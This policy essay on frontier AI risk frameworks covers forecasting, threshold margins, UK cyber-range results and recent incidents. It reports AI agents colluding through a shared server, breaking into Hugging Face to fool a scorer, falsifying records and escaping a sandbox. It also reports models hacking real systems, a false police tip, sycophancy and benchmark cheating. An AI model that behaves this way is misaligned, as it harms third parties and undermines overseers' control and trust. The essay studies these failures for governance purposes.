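Resilience is weakest against irreversible harm. It can limit deaths in an epidemic but not reverse them, and it offers little if people permanently lose control of a model. Much of it also takes years to build. A government that starts refitting its hospitals today will probably finish after developers have trained several more generations of models.

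### Deciding when to lift a limit

The table compares these protections on three points. They differ most in the last column, which applies when someone wants to relax a limit.

| Protection | Surprises it can catch | Cost if there is no hazard | Does relaxing it require a judgement about hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | All three kinds, unless reinforcement learning supplies the ability | Everyone waits for useful abilities | Yes |
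| Computation cap | All three kinds, until more efficient training gets under it | Everyone waits for useful abilities | Yes |
| Computation threshold for duties | None directly, but it brings the model under scrutiny | Testing and paperwork | Yes, if officials raise the threshold |
| Approval before release | Mostly overshoot, and more with a staged release | A delay for every model | Yes, for each model |
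| Strict liability | All three kinds, after the harm and up to what the developer can pay | Insurance premiums | There is no limit to lift |
| Resilience | Any that strike a protected system and leave time to recover | Upkeep, which often has other benefits | There is no limit to lift |

Altman and Brockman intend their limits to move. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their article, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if passing each limit really requires proof of adequate safeguards, but it shows how much the proposal depends on what counts as proof.

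Pachocki's condition is clever because it concerns the ability to monitor models and doesn't mention hazards, but someone still has to decide what a monitor should look for. In the bank run, a program that read each copy's reasoning would find thousands of sensible explanations for moving a customer's savings. It would raise an alarm only if someone had already thought to ask what happens when all the copies reach the same conclusion. Better monitoring would help most with models that deceive people or try to escape control, and most lists of hazards already include those.

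The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a stricter condition. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. Scientists could hardly agree on that without discussing what might go wrong, and they could all miss a hazard that nobody had listed. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find a way soon.

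He prefers caps on computation, followed by compulsory delays before companies deploy new models. A delay has a practical advantage over the other limits because it ends on a fixed date and nobody has to certify that the model is safe. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for certain research works this way. The wait makes the model less dangerous only if someone uses the two weeks to find out what it can do.

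## Whether new capabilities can be forecast

A safeguard that takes nine months to build is of little use if the developer learns only a week before release that it is needed. How well a framework, or a protection outside it, works for a new capability therefore depends partly on how much warning people get.

People who disagree about whether new capabilities can be forecast often have different kinds of forecast in mind. A score forecast predicts how well models will do on an existing test. A threshold forecast, which the EU's Code requires for risk tiers, predicts when a model will cross a stated line, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A novelty forecast predicts which abilities will turn out to matter even though nobody is testing for them yet. Forecasters do best on scores and worse on thresholds, and hardly anyone has a track record on novelty.

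### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well, so extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the improvement. If most abilities behaved like this, even forecasts of scores would fail.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole number right about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). At 70 percent accuracy per digit it will score 17 percent, and at 90 percent, 59 percent. As accuracy per digit rises steadily, the test score stays near zero at first and then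 rises sharply.

Forecasters can make easier predictions by tracking accuracy on individual digits instead of whole answers. This is less reassuring for safety, because many harms also require every step to work. Someone trying to make a virus, for example, gains little from completing four steps out of five.

Performance on individual tasks has stayed hard to predict. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho pooled existing data to test whether small models' scores on a task predict those of larger models. They found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

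Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast. The evaluator METR fits a curve to a model's results on more than a hundred software tasks, measuring each task's length by how long it takes human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days counting only from 2023, and every 89 days counting only from 2024.

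Even this trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR changed the set of tasks. The same update raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent, though the model had not changed.

Trends can also break soon after somebody extrapolates them. *Think Fast* estimated models' time horizon, a measure of how hard a task they can do, when they don't write out their reasoning. This matters because some monitors read what a model writes. With data up to April 2026, the paper's median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

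### How forecasters have done

Several groups have asked people to predict AI progress and later checked the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel from spring 2026.

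| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| 2022 tournament | Will AI score as highly as it did on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2025? | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | It did |
| 2025 survey | Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
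| 2025 survey | Best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, by the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| 2025 survey | Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 2026 panel | Longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | Already 3.1 hours on 8 May |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but many of the forecasters had information that arrived partway through the survey. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 percent to 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Lifland, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, counts 275 ranked forecasters who answered after the announcement and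 138 who answered before it, so two thirds of them made their predictions after the jump.

Three days before the 2026 panel's survey closed, METR published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that nearly matched the median forecast for the whole year.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Lifland reports that two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, made their worst forecasts on a test of AI research engineering, where they predicted faster progress than happened. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario had predicted. But every clear miss in the table is an underestimate, and the largest miss in the 2025 survey was on hacking, which nearly every developer lists as a hazard.

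In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the group's median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, across the 38 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules. Regulators should still require a developer that predicts slower progress than the trend to explain why.

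AI has mostly crossed capability thresholds earlier than forecasters expected. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts about AI and epidemics. Most expected that AI would not match a strong team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until at least 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Working closely with AI doesn't seem to prevent this error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher who now works at METR found their own forecasts about software engineering much too conservative a month after making them.

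### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure and predict their hacking ability. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, is a small network with weak security. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms.

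A later version of the same model solved the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve. Anyone who made new forecasts only when a model with a new name came out would have missed this improvement.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a security-reviewed design and no intentionally planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

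Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. She also quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions were unrealistic in ways that mostly favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news explainer, gives the fullest account:

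- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no passwords or other login credentials.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

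The test therefore does not show whether either Astra model could break in from outside or avoid a competent security team. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, though AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

### Which forecasts gave warning

Anyone following test scores had good reason to expect models to get much better at hacking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than the faster trend implied. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

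Shortly before the Zero Energy result, the security company Irregular compared the same two generations of model on its FrontierCyber test. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge at the top level. A careful reader of those scores would have expected GPT-6 Astra to do better on Zero Energy, but probably not to go from no successes to 11 out of 11.

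Schaeffer's arithmetic helps explain the difference, because it shows how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely succeeds into one that usually does. If an attack requires 30 correct moves in a row, a model that gets each move right 90 percent of the time will complete it in about 4 percent of attempts, and one that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will complete it in about 74 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can go back and retry.

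Partial progress is a better early signal than the number of completed attacks. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. The older model never finished the attack, so a count of completed attacks would have missed its progress. A framework could require the developer to record how far a model gets in each failed attempt, and to treat a steady rise as a reason to prepare safeguards. This is harder in a range like Zero Energy, where nobody can list the steps of an attack in advance.

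AISI's forecasts of when AI would reach particular levels of ability were wrong. It had stated that its trend could not predict this, and it still expected the Zero Energy range to last longer than it did. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. AISI was wrong even though it chose the range's difficulty, had early access to models and employed specialists, so a developer's own estimate of when it will reach the next risk tier deserves at least as much doubt.

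OpenAI gave the most useful warning in August, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI was measuring a model it already had, so this was early detection and not a forecast, but everyone outside the company had nearly four months' notice before AISI's results supported the rating in December. Requiring companies to report such findings promptly may therefore help a regulator more than requiring them to make forecasts.

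Evaluators did not need to forecast new capabilities to start testing for hacking. But both Astra models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen in its ranges before. A test built only around known techniques might have missed this behavior.

### How much margin a threshold needs

If developers can't predict when a model will reach a dangerous level of an ability, they can set the threshold for action lower. How much lower depends on how fast the ability grows. An ability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is 8 for d = 4 and about 3.3 for d = 7.

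The relevant period is the longest time between two tests plus the time the developer needs to install safeguards, which is not always a year. If this total is t months and the ability doubles every d months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in that time. To be ready before a model reaches a dangerous level L, the developer has to act when a test shows a level of L ÷ 2^(t/d).

Suppose experts decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human 40 hours. The developer tests every six months and needs three months to install its safeguards, so t is 9 months. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task the model can complete grows by a factor of 2^(9/4.7), or about 3.8, before the safeguards are ready. The developer should act when the model can reliably complete tasks of 40 ÷ 3.8, or roughly 10.6, hours. The table repeats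 the calculation for other published doubling times.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | When to act, if 40 hours is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 18 hours |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 15 hours |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 13 hours |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 11 hours |
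| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 9 hours |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 5 hours |

A developer that had set its threshold at 18 hours using AISI's November estimate would have needed to lower it to 11 hours just three months later, when AISI published its February estimate. Planning for the faster end of the table would be sensible, because the two hacking models that AISI tested next exceeded its February trend and acting too late is much worse than acting early.

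Testing more often allows a smaller margin. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, the growth it had to allow for between tests rose from about 1.6 times to 2.4 times at AISI's February pace. At that pace, growth between California's yearly framework reviews would be nearly sixfold. METR's template avoids some of this problem by requiring a test at every doubling of effective compute, so tests become more frequent when training speeds up.

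The formula assumes steady growth, but capabilities can jump when a new model arrives. The longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours when the 2026 panel's survey opened and 3.1 hours less than three weeks later, because METR had added one model. A margin should therefore be at least as large as the biggest jump between one model and the next, however short the interval between tests. Task length is also an imperfect proxy for danger. A model that handles tasks twice as long might be no more useful to a criminal, or it might be the first that can complete an attack.

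Frontier models are already at the edge of what existing tests can measure. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the longest task in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours. A low threshold therefore has a second advantage, because these tests can measure a horizon of 11 hours but not one of 40. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not give a firm 50 percent horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. No plausible safety margin can cover an error that large, so the developer would need harder tests or would have to assume that the model had crossed the threshold.

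### Forecasting abilities that nobody tests

These calculations start from an ability that somebody is already measuring. Forecasting tournaments have the same limit, because organisers need a question with a clear answer before anyone can predict it. Even more or better forecasters in 2022 could not have given a probability for an ability that the organisers had not thought to ask about.

Score forecasts can still help people think of possible dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy rather than from deliberate training. Other dangerous capabilities may arise in the same way. A developer that expects its next model to be much better at finding patterns in large tables could ask who keeps such tables and what they would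 pay to know. That question might lead it to the model that predicts serious illness from shopping records, but would be much less likely to lead it to the bank run, which doesn't depend on an improvement in any one skill.

A developer can also estimate how often its models will have unexpected abilities, even if it can't predict what those abilities will be. Suppose it keeps a log of abilities that its staff discovered only after training, and finds at least one serious surprise in three of its last ten models. If it plans to release four models next year, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of a serious surprise, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent. Ten models are a small sample and the next ones may differ, but a developer with that record can't reasonably schedule its releases as though nothing unexpected will happen. It could keep testers available and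 leave several weeks before each launch to investigate what they find.

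## Whether past harms were on the lists

Critics of fixed lists expect the next serious harm to be one that nobody named. Enough has gone wrong with frontier models since 2025 to check this prediction against a few events. Two useful questions about each event are whether it was an overshoot, a new route or an unlisted hazard, and whether the developer failed to name the hazard, measure it or act on what it knew.

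### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task with software tools) was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it gives its customers' models to measure how well the models could hack. Some of the problems probably had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93 percent of the problems that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

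The agents could discuss them because their sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They broke into its production systems and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

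Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that the agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a valid answer to any problem. They had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

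The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, which they analysed largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the main evidence about what the company knew comes from the company. In a technical report published on the same day, OpenAI described these warnings:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
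|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
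| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The June decision is the hardest to excuse, because responders had found one message board 11 days before agents set up another, which they used for the attack.

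### What OpenAI's frameworks covered

OpenAI had named this hazard 15 months earlier, in the cybersecurity section of its *Preparedness Framework*. It warned that models able to get around its sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and limit every other risk. The EU's Code also came close to naming the route. The EU AI Office published the Code in July 2025, almost exactly a year before the attack, and it lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider.

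Neither document described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents finding each other and dividing up the work. The Code lists collusion as something to consider but does not require a test for it. OpenAI's framework also mentions collusion, but only between a model and the AI system that oversees it. The attack was therefore a new route to a listed hazard. It also went somewhat beyond that hazard, because the agents found and combined several previously unknown software flaws.

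The larger gap was in timing. OpenAI had the right hazard on its list, but most of the duties applied at a later stage than the testing of unreleased models. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A test of an unreleased model is arguably not a deployment, even if it involves tens of thousands of agents. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* names loss of control, but OpenAI applies the framework to released models and only "in some cases" to models used internally.

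In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of violating this clause by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. So a company can name a hazard in its plan and still have room to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

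OpenAI could also have measured the problem. It already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but had not done so on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring techniques using lessons from the attack. Still, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reads the company's report as a clear admission that its monitoring was inadequate.

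Failing to name the route mattered less than failing to measure and failing to act, and OpenAI's new rules address those last two failures. They require monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had applied that rule to the June alert, they would probably have stopped the test.

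### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI's technical report instead blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

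The two sides are describing the event at different levels of detail. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would attack another company over a scoring rule that did not exist. One of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and discusses what surprised her. But a model that is good at hacking might well get out of a sandbox, and OpenAI had written down that possibility. American courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

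This combination of circumstances was also less rare than it sounds. OpenAI's models had never solved those 198 problems, OpenAI knew that models often cheat when they are stuck, and one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages in May. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had described another escape a day before it took responsibility for the attack. In that case, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. This helps California's argument if OpenAI knew about the escape before 8 July.

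OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit may also help California. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but if every major lab had identified the challenge, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

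Anyone judging this now has to allow for hindsight. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others had the same information but also learned that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not paying. An alert that looks damning in a table of five warnings may have arrived among hundreds of harmless ones, and OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff handled that month.

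OpenAI seems undecided about how far it can be excused for not acting sooner on signals that are clearer in hindsight. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have triggered".

### The laws behind the lawsuits

The title page of California's complaint cites two laws, but not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, such as a factory that poisons a neighbourhood's air.

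The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles a violation of SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework, but in the introduction the state uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes were misleading. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53 in this case.

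California probably had practical reasons to lead with older laws. SB 53 provides for capped penalties, but the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. A breach of the framework would also be hard to prove, because OpenAI's warning about sandbox escapes is not in the document that counts under SB 53.

OpenAI might not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but mostly to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated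 to deceive humans".

The older laws don't depend on a list of AI hazards, so they can apply to harms nobody anticipated. But they have their own tests of what a company knew. In California's case against lead paint makers, which an appeals court decided in 2017, the state had to show that the companies actually knew about the hazard. That may be why the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

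A second lawsuit from November makes a much broader claim about what the companies knew. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four non-profit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI and argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepts this as knowledge of the hazard, almost any harm from a frontier model will count as foreseeable. A court may prefer California's narrower argument, which is based on a particular test environment and particular warnings.

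### Anthropic's test incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

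These models did not have to escape from anything, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

Hacking is a familiar hazard, but in these incidents it also came about by a new route, the test itself. A score on a hacking test shows whether a model can break into a network, but not whether it will stop when the network turns out to belong to somebody else. Before that failure of measurement there was a more ordinary one. Checking that the test network was closed would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models were inclined to do.

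Anthropic's policy covers misalignment, but its main procedures apply only to catastrophic risk, and none of these incidents did damage on that scale. They were still valuable warnings, and a framework that requires a response only to catastrophic risk may miss small accidents that show how a large one could happen.

Two other events listed in the non-profits' complaint fit the usual categories less well. In one, an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The other involved access to paywalled vote-count data from Georgia. A false tip could lead police to an innocent person, but neither OpenAI's four categories nor California's definition of catastrophic risk obviously covers it.

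### Harm to users' mental health

Some people become dependent on chatbots, and chatbots sometimes encourage users' delusions or thoughts of suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have since brought similar cases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not list harm to mental health, but the company knew about part of the hazard. Its August 2024 report on the safety of GPT-4o discussed users' emotional reliance on the model. In April 2025, ten days after revising the framework, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

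OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that decision. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, so they had no measurement to support their concern. The company's other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so it released the update.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed.

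The harm would be very hard to detect in public statistics. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so a group of 800 million would have about 72,000 suicides a year without any effect from chatbots. If a chatbot caused another 1,000, the total would rise by 1.4 percent, which is easily lost in ordinary yearly variation. These deaths also would not meet California's definition, which requires a single incident.

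The frameworks did not list this hazard, although it had been foreseen. The Code includes public mental health among its examples, and OpenAI had published its estimates seven months before it issued a framework for the Code, which left mental health out. OpenAI may have decided that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and the Code would allow it to omit the risk for that reason. If so, a better search for hazards would have made no difference, because the rules for which risks count excluded this one.

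The framework omitted harms to users' mental health, but other measures address some of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. California passed a separate law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A narrow list of catastrophic hazards is easier to defend when somebody is clearly responsible for addressing the serious harms it omits.

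### Chemical lists and general duties

AI has only a few cases to examine, but the US chemical industry has been regulated through both lists and general duties for decades. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a safety standard for processes that use large amounts of dangerous chemicals, including 137 that it names. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later issued its own list to address accidents that could harm people outside a plant.

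*Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, a 2002 report by the US Chemical Safety Board, examined 167 serious accidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction went out of control. Forty-eight of the accidents killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's process safety rules covered.

The main difficulty is that reactivity depends on combinations and conditions. In 1995 an explosion killed five workers at a plant in Lodi, New Jersey, that was blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list, but the mixture reacted violently after water got into it. The Hugging Face attack was similar in one respect. An agent working alone might have remained stuck in its sandbox, but hundreds together got into another company's systems. Testing one agent at a time can miss such effects,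 as a list of single chemicals does.

More than 90 percent of the accidents involved hazards that the lists had missed but that were already described in publicly available literature. Among the accidents for which the Board had information about causes, over 60 percent involved poor systems for identifying hazards or evaluating processes. These findings support a duty to search, because an ordinary search of the literature would often have found the danger.

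The Board recommended that both federal agencies extend their rules to reactive hazards. New Jersey extended its own rules in 2003, listing groups of chemicals by structure as well as individual substances so that the rules could cover mixtures no official had thought of. Ammonium nitrate had caused one of the worst industrial disasters in American history in 1947, but it was on neither federal agency's process safety list in 2013, when it exploded at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. OSHA was still consulting on whether to cover reactive hazards in 2022 and had not changed its rule by 2025.

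General duties are supposed to fill such gaps, but the one for workplaces, which dates from 1970, covers only "recognized hazards". To prove a violation, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

A company's own records can prove that it recognised a hazard. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, OSHA cited the company under the general duty, and a federal appeal court upheld the citation in 2014, relying partly on SeaWorld's safety procedures and its records of earlier incidents. This gives a careless company some reason to write less down, although it can still be liable for a hazard that the rest of its industry recognises.

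The EPA's general duty, which Congress added in 1990, is broader as written than the workplace duty. Companies that handle extremely hazardous substances must use appropriate assessment techniques to identify the hazards of an accidental release, whether or not the substance is on a list. But Congress specified that this duty applies in the same manner and to the same extent as the workplace duty, which narrows it towards hazards that people already recognise.

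An open duty for AI developers would probably narrow in the same way, because a court needs some standard for deciding what a company should have found. It could still have covered most of the events described here. OpenAI had recognised sandbox escape in its framework, and the monitors it was already using elsewhere were a feasible way to reduce the risk. The workplace duty would not have applied, since the attack was unlikely to kill or injure anyone, so a version for AI would need a broader definition of harm. Even that version would do little about the invented bank run until somebody published a convincing account of how it could happen.

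### How much a few cases can show

These events count against the strongest criticism of lists. Developers had named the hazard involved in the break-ins at Hugging Face and during Anthropic's tests, and the people who left mental health out of frameworks knew about that risk. But the break-ins all came from tests of hacking, so they fall under a listed hazard, as expected.

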